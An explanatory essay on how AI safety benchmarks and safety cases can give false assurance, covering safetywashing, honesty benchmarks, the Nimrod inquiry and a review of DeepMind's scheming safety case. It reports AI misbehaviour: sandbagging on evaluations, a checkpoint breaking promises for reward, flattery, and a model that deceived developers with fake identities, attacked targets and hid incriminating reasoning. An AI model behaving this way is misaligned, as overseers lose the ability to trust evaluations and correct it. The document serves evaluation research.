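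A safety benchmark can mislead people even if nobody trains a model to do well on it. A new model may score higher just because it knows more or reasons better. In the equation U = V + X, general capability then raises the score U by raising the error X. As with a faulty reward model, people see the higher score and wrongly conclude that the system has become safer.

### Three tests for an honesty benchmark

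Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. As Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, explain, the idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits such as personality that they couldn't observe directly. They look for several kinds of evidence:

- Convergent validity: the test agrees with other measures of the same property. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should show some agreement if they all measure mathematical reasoning.
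- Discriminant validity: the test doesn't merely duplicate measures of different properties.
- Predictive validity: scores forecast later behaviour, which for a safety benchmark means behaviour in use.

Suppose the honesty laboratory checks its assistant with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can do well on it by knowing the facts, whereas honesty requires a model to say what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave each model a task with a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement, then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believed. They counted a statement that contradicted the model's belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy.

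The US poverty rate in 2020, for example, was 11.4%. A model that believes it was 9% and says so under pressure is wrong but honest, while a model that believes it was 11.4% but writes 4% is lying.

Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.) In an earlier set of models, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with computing power. TruthfulQA therefore behaves like a test of accuracy, and it has poor convergent and discriminant validity as a test of honesty.

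MASK counts evasive answers as not lying, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. It also ignores lies of omission. To test its predictive validity, evaluators would have to check whether models with higher scores deceive people less in real use. The o3 checkpoint that kept or broke its promise depending on the reward it expected shows how a benchmark could fail this test while passing the others.

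### How much of a safety score is capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large comparison of safety benchmarks with general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They started with a table of scores, B, which had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the set of weights, PC₁, along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

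Capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

A single capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where needed so that a higher benchmark score always meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
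| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Language puzzles chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a measure of alignment | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Social bias where the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
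| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias where the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking acts in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the benchmarks in the top half of the table are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues put about half of the safety benchmarks they studied in this group.

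A benchmark's name did not reliably indicate whether its scores rose with capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both count as tests of robustness to attack, but only ANLI scores rose with capability. BBQ includes clear questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, yet Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, reported results on the clear questions as evidence of safety.

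A strongly negative correlation also means capability largely determines the score. WMDP is as closely tied to capability as QuALITY, but a developer can't use WMDP to make a bigger model look safer, because bigger models do worse on it.

Sometimes a safety benchmark's scoring formula rewards capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. It is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, entirely because the second is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that better Brier scores went with higher accuracy across language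 models, with a correlation of 0.96, but that the correlation fell to 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarized these results online, and a commenter objected to the method. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training. The correlations might therefore describe the history of AI development and reveal little about the benchmarks. One of the authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal connection and depend on which models researchers choose.

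Base models provide a partial check because they have had no safety training. Across 27 of them, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, so safety training can't explain the whole relationship. But the commenter was right that such relationships can change. TruthfulQA scores originally fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, and began to rise only with still larger models.

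Another commenter pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure how much a score changes. If a benchmark score rose only from 90.1 to 90.6 as models became much more capable, its correlation with capability could be perfect, but developers would have only a small rise to advertise.

Desai and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026 with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently, and many pairs within the "refusal", "safety detection" and "bias" groups had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties. Either way, when a developer reports a single bias score, another bias benchmark might have ranked the models differently.

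Their results on capability partly support *Safetywashing*. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of "reasoning" and "knowledge" were no easier to tell apart, so the problem isn't confined to safety. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the man may be biased or may just be reasoning badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

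Desai and colleagues also grouped benchmarks by scoring method, separating only those scored by a language model from all the others. Sharing a scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks, but sharing a label such as "honesty" did not. Two honesty tests could therefore agree because the same kind of judge scored both.

Some safety benchmarks reward models for favoring one response regardless of the input. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a refusal score can rise because a model has become more cautious about everything. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme case in R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, though all of them could tell safe records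 from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues found no consistent link between capability and safety in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Capability correlated with success at ordinary tasks at 0.60. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found almost no correlation between capability and safety (about 0.10).

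A correlation found in a small sample can disappear in a larger one. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation among 18 models was 0.02.

These studies support a narrower claim than the word "safetywashing" may suggest. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics or facts tend to rise with capability, but scores on tests of how it usually behaves often don't. A developer can therefore show a rising safety score by choosing tests of knowledge.

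### When more capability does mean more safety

A developer might reply that a capability gain can be a real safety gain. If a new model answers questions about drug interactions more accurately, it will make fewer dangerous mistakes when people ask about their medicines. Capability then raises true utility V rather than the error X. A correlation of 0.8 between capability and a safety score would appear whether capability raised V or X, so it can't show that the improvement is false.

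Ren and colleagues accept that capability improves some properties, including truthfulness, but argue that other risks grow with it. In their data, more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Capability's correlations with safety scores for this hazardous knowledge were between −0.81 and −0.88. The drug-interaction score may therefore be good evidence about medical mistakes, but it is no evidence that the model is safer overall.

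A model's better knowledge also doesn't always reach the user. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. People who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well on their own.

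A developer may also want to know whether a particular safety method worked. Suppose the honesty laboratory releases a larger model, trained with its honesty method, and the benchmark score rises from 60 to 75. If other models of the same capability average 74, the method accounts for about one point. This comparison is a fair way to judge the method, but it may understate how much safer the new model is, because it excludes any real safety benefit of greater capability. A developer who cites all 15 points as evidence for the honesty method is making the mistake that Ren and colleagues describe, even if the whole increase is a real improvement.

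### Does the score predict behaviour in use?

Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested whether benchmarks of this kind could predict which models would turn harmful during further training. They trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters on feedback from simulated users. Half of these users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to answers that pleased them in the short term, even if the answers were harmful. The researchers then measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the others.

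The table shows how this harm correlated with capability and with three benchmark scores from before the training. A useful safety benchmark should have a strongly negative correlation in every column.

| | Therapy chatbot | General advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | −0.63 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Sycophancy | 0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrim-Eval | −0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Jailbreaks | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

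None of the benchmarks passes. Sycophancy scores predicted harm well in the advice setting, where a model had to infer from a user's style that the user wanted approval, but not in the therapy setting. Capability predicted harm in the advice setting slightly better than sycophancy scores did, and sycophancy worsens with capability, so capability may explain some of the benchmark's success. Models with safer Discrim-Eval scores were less harmful as therapists but more harmful on political questions. These results come from eleven small models and simulated users, so they can't establish how frontier models would behave. Still, the correlations changed sign between settings, which is a good reason not to assume that a safety score from one use applies to another.

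*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most differ from real use in obvious ways. About 68% test only single exchanges, but risk can build up over a conversation in which every turn looks safe, as *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* points out. About 81% cover only kinds of harm that researchers had already identified. Scores on some refusal datasets also depend on the surface wording of the requests.

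Even an accurate refusal rate doesn't show how often people will receive harmful answers. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

Estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed to refuse sexual requests about seven times as often. But self-harm requests made up only 0.05% of a large collection of real conversations, while requests for sexual content made up 5.93%. By the paper's formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in every 110, or roughly 800 times as often. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content than its formula gives. The calculation also leaves out severity, and one answer about self-harm may do far more damage than many sexual ones.

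*Safety Washing*, a 2026 framework, tries to formalize this gap between benchmark results and behaviour in use. It uses the term more broadly than Ren and colleagues did, for any systematic overestimate of a language model's safety by current evaluations. It separates ordinary distribution shift, in which real requests differ from test questions, from what it calls structural decoupling of benchmark safety and real behaviour. More realistic questions should help with distribution shift, but a test of knowledge still wouldn't measure honesty. The framework also describes five mechanisms that produce the overestimate, cites published results as evidence for each, and turns them into an audit index.

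### Making developers justify the claim

Few benchmark papers contain the evidence needed to check their validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often targeted vague properties such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 35% compared the benchmark with similar ones, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

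Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions should have to supply this evidence before they rely on an AI system's output for important decisions. Their "Validity Case" is a reasoned account of the evidence for one claim. It resembles a safety case, but is used to assess whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a result. The institution must substantiate the claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and give people an effective way to challenge it. If the evidence falls short, the institution has to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. It may not hide a serious weakness by averaging it with strengths into a single risk score.

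The proposal was designed for judgements about people. In its main example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts how long applicants will stay in a job, and takes a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence. The model's accuracy doesn't justify that reading, because people also leave jobs with bad working conditions.

The honesty laboratory would make the same kind of leap if it treated a TruthfulQA score as a measure of honesty. Mukundan and colleagues show that if two explanations fit all the observations equally well, collecting more observations of the same kind can't show which is right. Another 10,000 TruthfulQA questions would therefore leave the laboratory unsure whether its assistant had become more honest or only better informed. It would need a different kind of measurement, such as MASK's separate check of what the model believes. Until then, the laboratory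 could claim that the assistant repeats fewer common misconceptions. It could use that claim in deciding whether to let the assistant answer general-knowledge questions, but not to justify letting the assistant report on its own work without supervision.

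## What happens to a safety case that rests on a misleading score?

Operators of railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft have long had to write safety cases, which explain why their systems are safe enough to use. Some AI developers now write them too. A safety case that relies on a misleading score can lead a developer to deploy a system that isn't safe enough.

In a common notation, a safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this train can stop within 800 metres". Evidence is a record of what people observed, such as a table of stopping distances, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these. If a train took 900 metres to stop last week, that is a rebutting defeater, because it suggests the claim is false. If engineers tested the brakes only on dry rails,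 that is an undercutting defeater. The claim may still be true, but their measurements, even if accurate, aren't enough reason to believe it.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that a system can't cause a particular harm. A control argument is that the system could cause the harm, but safeguards will stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm, but people can trust it not to. The honesty laboratory needs a trustworthiness argument, since any system that can write sentences can write false ones.

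### The premise that the laboratory leaves out

Suppose the laboratory wants its assistant to answer customers' questions without anyone checking the answers. Its first draft of a safety case has one claim, "the model is honest enough to deploy", and one piece of evidence, "its honesty score rose". The claim doesn't follow from the evidence until the laboratory adds two premises:

1. The average honesty score rose from 5 to 8 during training.
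2. The score still tracks honesty after training that optimized against it.
3. Therefore the assistant is more honest than it was.
4. An assistant with that much added honesty is honest enough for this use.
5. Therefore the assistant is honest enough to deploy.

People are likely to notice premise 4 and argue about how much is "enough". Premise 2 is easier to overlook because the reward model did well when the laboratory checked it on ordinary answers before training.

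The theorems on heavy-tailed error and on error that depends on quality are both undercutting defeaters for premise 2, because they show that the score can rise while true utility stays flat. Neither contradicts premise 1, so the laboratory can't answer them by checking its arithmetic or averaging the score over more answers. The theorems show that premise 2 needs its own evidence, such as experts' ratings of answers from the trained model, but they don't prove that it is false for this assistant.

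Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The laboratory's case falls short of that standard as long as premise 2 has no support, no matter how high the score rises.

### What one doubtful premise costs

Let x be the probability that premise 2 fails, given everything the laboratory has seen. Let p be the probability that the assistant is unsafe (here, too dishonest for the job) if premise 2 holds, and r the same probability if it fails. Then

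P(unsafe) = x · r + (1 − x) · p

If the score no longer tracks honesty, it gives the laboratory no reason to think r is low. A cautious evaluator can assume the worst, r = 1, which gives an upper bound:

P(unsafe) ≤ x + (1 − x) · p

With x = 0.10 and p = 0.01, the risk could be as high as 0.109, almost eleven times the figure the laboratory would get by ignoring premise 2. The table compares two ways of adding evidence. Further tests that also depend on premise 2 can reduce p, but not x.

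| Evidence | x | p | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| More tests that share premise 2 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Many more such tests | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.100 |
| Original tests, plus evidence for premise 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.060 |

Reducing p a hundredfold lowers the bound by less than one percentage point, while halving x lowers it by almost five.

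Assuming r = 1 may be too pessimistic. If true utility stayed flat, the assistant is as honest as it was before training, and the laboratory may know something about that earlier model. If the earlier model had a 30% chance of being too dishonest for the job, the total risk is 0.039, and about three-quarters of that still comes from the possibility that premise 2 has failed.

Good results can also increase x. Imagine 1,000 laboratories, each testing one assistant. In 100 of them, the score no longer tracks honesty and every assistant passes. In the other 900, half the assistants are honest and pass, and the rest fail. That makes 550 passes, of which 100, or 18%, come from a broken score. An evaluator who started with x at 0.10 should therefore raise it to 0.18 after seeing a pass, because an assistant is more likely to pass when the score is broken.

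Barrett and colleagues ran into similar arithmetic when they applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To have 95% confidence in the whole, an evaluator would need about 99.3% confidence in each one:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

This calculation multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the components fail independently. Adding up the doubts works however the failures are related, and it gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. If one of the seven were the laboratory's premise 2, with only 90% confidence, overall confidence would fall to about 86%. It couldn't rise above 90% even if the other six were certain.

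Barrett and colleagues suspect that 99.3% would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and that a complete case would be harder still. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. How much they help depends on how often the arguments fail for the same reason. If the laboratory had two arguments, each with a 10% chance of resting on a false premise, and their failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. If half of each argument's failures came from a common cause, such as a bias towards modest phrasing in both the reward model and a second judge, both would fail about 5% of the time.

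Another option they describe is for a developer to make a weaker claim that it can be more confident in. For example, a company could claim that the chance of damage above a certain sum is at most a stated percentage, rather than that there is no risk. But if the honesty laboratory weakened "the assistant is honest" to "the assistant rarely lies" and kept citing the score, its case would still depend on premise 2, and x would be the same.

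A value like 0.10 for x is also hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, which pools estimates from a panel of experts, but used language models instead. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models that share a mistaken assumption could reproduce the same wrong number. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence at all, though they thought trying improved the safety case.

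### Safety work that can't reveal danger

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. They find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. An honesty test that every assistant passes is an extreme case. Dishonest assistants are as likely to pass as honest ones, so a pass is no evidence of honesty. The test still adds a number to the safety case and makes people feel that someone has checked.

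Activities much broader than a single test can also give false assurance. Scimex's *'Illusion of certainty' means more Pike Rivers are likely* reports on a study of the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where a methane explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The mine had safety training, auditors and well-qualified staff. The researchers concluded that these weren't enough to prevent the disaster and may have given people an "illusion of certainty".

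The loss of a British military aircraft is a clearer example, because investigators could compare the safety case with the hazard it was supposed to control. On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance plane Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a very hot pipe, most likely after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why nobody had dealt with the danger.

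The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up most of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence team finished it in 2005. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team didn't read them carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable".

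A reader who saw only that rating would have had no reason to worry, although the underlying reports showed that BAE hadn't properly assessed the hazard. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The people involved with the Nimrod relied on an unexamined premise much like the laboratory's. They widely assumed that the plane was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. During those years, engineers had added the refuelling equipment, the fleet had aged, and the RAF had begun to use it more heavily. The safety record was real, but part of it came from before these changes, so anyone who cited it needed a reason to think it still applied. The accident isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because nobody had optimized the Nimrod's ratings the way training optimizes a score.

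In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how little the work on the Nimrod's safety case had involved the aircraft itself. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave also observed that people writing military safety cases tended to argue that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors had often checked whether people followed the right process, but not whether the argument was any good.

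### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

AI safety cases are newer, and outsiders have reviewed few of them in detail. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time. It is an inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to the case, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning that it knows about its own circumstances and can use that knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and lacking either ability would be enough to make it safe in this respect.

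Here low scores are reassuring, because the tests measure dangerous abilities. The premise corresponding to the laboratory's is that a model that fails these tests lacks those abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested that premise in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0 and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counteract the bias of people who write a safety case for their own product. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original conclusion doesn't follow.

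The first counter-case is that a model could be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out. A model with enough situational awareness to recognize a test could fail it on purpose, so a low score might come from the ability that the test was meant to rule out.

The reviewers also found less independent evidence than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model might understand its situation well but fail all nine because it was bad at using tools or gave up too easily. In the terms of the earlier bound, repeating this kind of test reduces p but not x. The reviewers thought only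 two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support, one asking the model to cover its tracks after a subversive act and the other asking it to evade an active monitor. They judged two others to be weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

The reviewers asked whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A probatively blind test would fail this check because its result would be equally likely either way. DeepMind's tests did provide some evidence. The reviewers found "moderate" support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show the tested behaviours, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in use. DeepMind had mostly tested the model by itself, in single sessions. A deployed system may also have tools, long-term memory and instructions that describe its surroundings, and these could supply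 some of the missing awareness.

More testing of the same kind couldn't make the safety case sound. The reviewers note that safety engineers typically look for failure probabilities of around one in a billion when a system could cause severe harm. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use closely, which is another premise that further trials can't establish. The reviewers therefore want developers to combine test results with other kinds of evidence, such as analysis of how the system could fail and checks on how the organization runs it.

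The other two counter-cases challenge DeepMind's reliance on human oversight and on testing the product without also assessing the organization. The safety case assumes that ordinary oversight already prevents human employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

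The CrowdStrike example counts against DeepMind's assumption, because a single change got past ordinary controls and did enormous damage without anyone hiding anything. Because it was an accident, it is weaker evidence of how well oversight would catch deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in economic damage.

They had to write that definition themselves because the safety case didn't contain one. They raised several other questions about its scope:

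- Whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- Whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools and memory around it.
- Whether it covered all severe harm from a misaligned model, as its main claim suggests, or only harm through scheming, as most of the text suggests.
- How anyone would know that the case had expired, given that DeepMind was actively improving abilities that support both stealth and situational awareness.

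On the last point, DeepMind had extended the case to the model's immediate successors for four months. The review appeared almost a year after the case, after that period had ended.

How much the criticism matters depends partly on what the safety case was for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it in one or had meant it as exploratory research. As research, it could be useful even with these gaps. The reviewers didn't have access to internal documents that might have answered some of their questions, and some reviewers were working on safety cases for the first time. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the paper's praise for the method isn't independent. The counter-cases are meant to show only that DeepMind hasn't justified such a strong conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

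DeepMind played a small part. Its staff clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues don't report any response to their criticisms.

### Does a safety case expose the problem or hide it?

A sceptic could conclude from the Nimrod accident that safety cases make false assurance worse, because they put weak evidence in an official document. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the accident in its criticism of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Diagrams can add to the problem. Haddon-Cave warned of "a false comfort in complexity" after seeing yards-long charts of safety arguments.

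Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them. He proposed shortening them, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "Risk Cases". He also wanted their workings to be visible on the outside, like the pipes of the Pompidou Centre in Paris.

The best argument for safety cases over bare scores is that they make the premises visible. A regulator who sees only that an assistant scored 8 for honesty has nothing specific to dispute. If the laboratory writes down premise 2, the regulator can ask for the evidence behind it and notice if there isn't any.

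The DeepMind review supports this argument. The reviewers first read the case independently, and together they noticed many of the problems they later worked out in detail. They could dispute the assumption about human oversight because DeepMind had included it in a diagram of its argument. DeepMind had also listed many of the defeaters itself, including sandbagging, tests that might be too specific, and the small number of humans used for comparison. If it had published only the model's low scores, outsiders would have had to guess at much of the reasoning.

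But writing down a weak premise doesn't fix it. DeepMind listed its defeaters and still concluded that the case would hold for the near future, without estimating how much risk the defeaters left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. A frank list of limitations can even make a conclusion more persuasive, if readers take it to mean that the developers have dealt with them. BAE's reports on the Nimrod recorded hazard H73 as open, but that didn't help because the people responsible for checking the reports didn't read them properly.

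A safety case therefore needs critics with the time and access to challenge it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that developers bring in external "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws in the argument. They also propose a way to prioritize defeaters, based on how likely each one is to be right, how much it would damage the case and how much work it would take to resolve. For the honesty laboratory, premise 2 would be near the top of the list, because the whole conclusion depends on it and experts could review 200 answers to find out whether most of the three-point gain is real.

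External review is slow by the standards of AI development. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for one round of criticism, and it acknowledges that developers under commercial pressure will want something quicker. It also raises the concern that public criticism could discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all. Publishing only scores instead would make a company harder to criticize without making its systems safer.

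## When does a mistaken belief in progress cause harm?

A developer's mistaken belief that a higher score means progress harms nobody until someone acts on it. The third premise is that the belief changes people's decisions, and the fourth is that the changed decisions cause harm that would not otherwise have happened. A small decision model shows when both premises are true.

### When a passed test changes the decision

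Suppose a developer gains 1 by releasing a safe system, loses 4 by releasing an unsafe one, and gets 0 by holding the system back. If p is the probability that the system is safe, the expected result of releasing it is

p · 1 − (1 − p) · 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 80%. The developer starts with 60% confidence, which is accurate, and runs a safety test. It believes that safe systems pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. If the system passes, Bayes' rule raises the developer's confidence to

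0.6 · 0.95 / (0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.20) ≈ 0.88

The developer therefore releases the system, expecting to gain about 0.4. But unsafe systems also pass 95% of the time, perhaps because training optimized them for a score with the same errors as the test. The pass was therefore no evidence of safety. The probability that the system is safe is still 60%, and the expected result of releasing it is −1. Without the test, the developer would have held the system back and got 0.

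The next table changes the starting confidence and then the confidence the developer requires.

| Starting confidence | Confidence required | Confidence after a pass | Without the test | After a pass | Change in expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 88% | Hold back | Release | −1 |
| 85% | 80% | 96% | Release | Release | None |
| 60% | 90% | 88% | Hold back | Hold back | None |

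In the last two rows the developer is just as wrong about the test, but the pass does no harm. The developer who starts at 85% would have released the system anyway, and the one who requires 90% still isn't convinced.

If a developer requires 80% confidence to release a system, a pass changes the decision only when the starting confidence is between about 46% and 80%. The expected loss is greatest, at about 1.7, at the bottom of that range, because developers there had the best reasons for doubt. A stricter requirement moves the range but doesn't remove it. For example, a developer who requires 90% and starts at 70% would reach 92% after a pass and release the system.

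Harm also requires the developer to be badly wrong about the test. If unsafe systems passed 35% of the time instead of the 20% the developer assumed, a pass would still justify just over 80% confidence that the system is safe, and releasing it would be the right decision. Ignoring tests altogether isn't a good remedy, because a test that worked as the developer believed would be worth 0.25 on average, since it would stop most unsafe releases and allow most safe ones.

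Incentives can also cause harm without any false belief. Suppose the public bears most of the loss from an unsafe release and the developer bears only 1 of the 4 units of loss. The developer needs only 50% confidence that the system is safe, so it releases the system at 60% whether or not anyone has tested it. The expected result for everyone together is still −1, but the score didn't cause that loss. False assurance matters most when the developer would have been careful if it had known the truth.

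### Early release

The GPT-4o update that flattered users is one of the clearest cases of a model being released too early, though OpenAI limited the damage by withdrawing it quickly. Users can recognize flattery fairly easily, but a system with less visible faults could stay in use much longer.

A developer's tests and an outside test can give opposite results, as a later release shows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company based this claim on a new suite of alignment evaluations and a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own tasks in Codex, its coding agent. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

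The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results on 28 September. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the institute found Astra made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better on ordinary coding tasks and worse when it has a chance to attack someone. Astra also often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. The head of AISI's alignment red team replied that Astra's reasoning about this was uncertain, and that the model attacked even targets it had described as real.

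Someone who took "better aligned" to cover every situation would have had false assurance. It is harder to tell whether the alignment results made OpenAI release the model too early. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use of Astra that involves tools. It also disclosed unfavourable findings, including that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. The release was therefore based on more than the favourable scores, and AISI's simulations don't show that the release did any damage.

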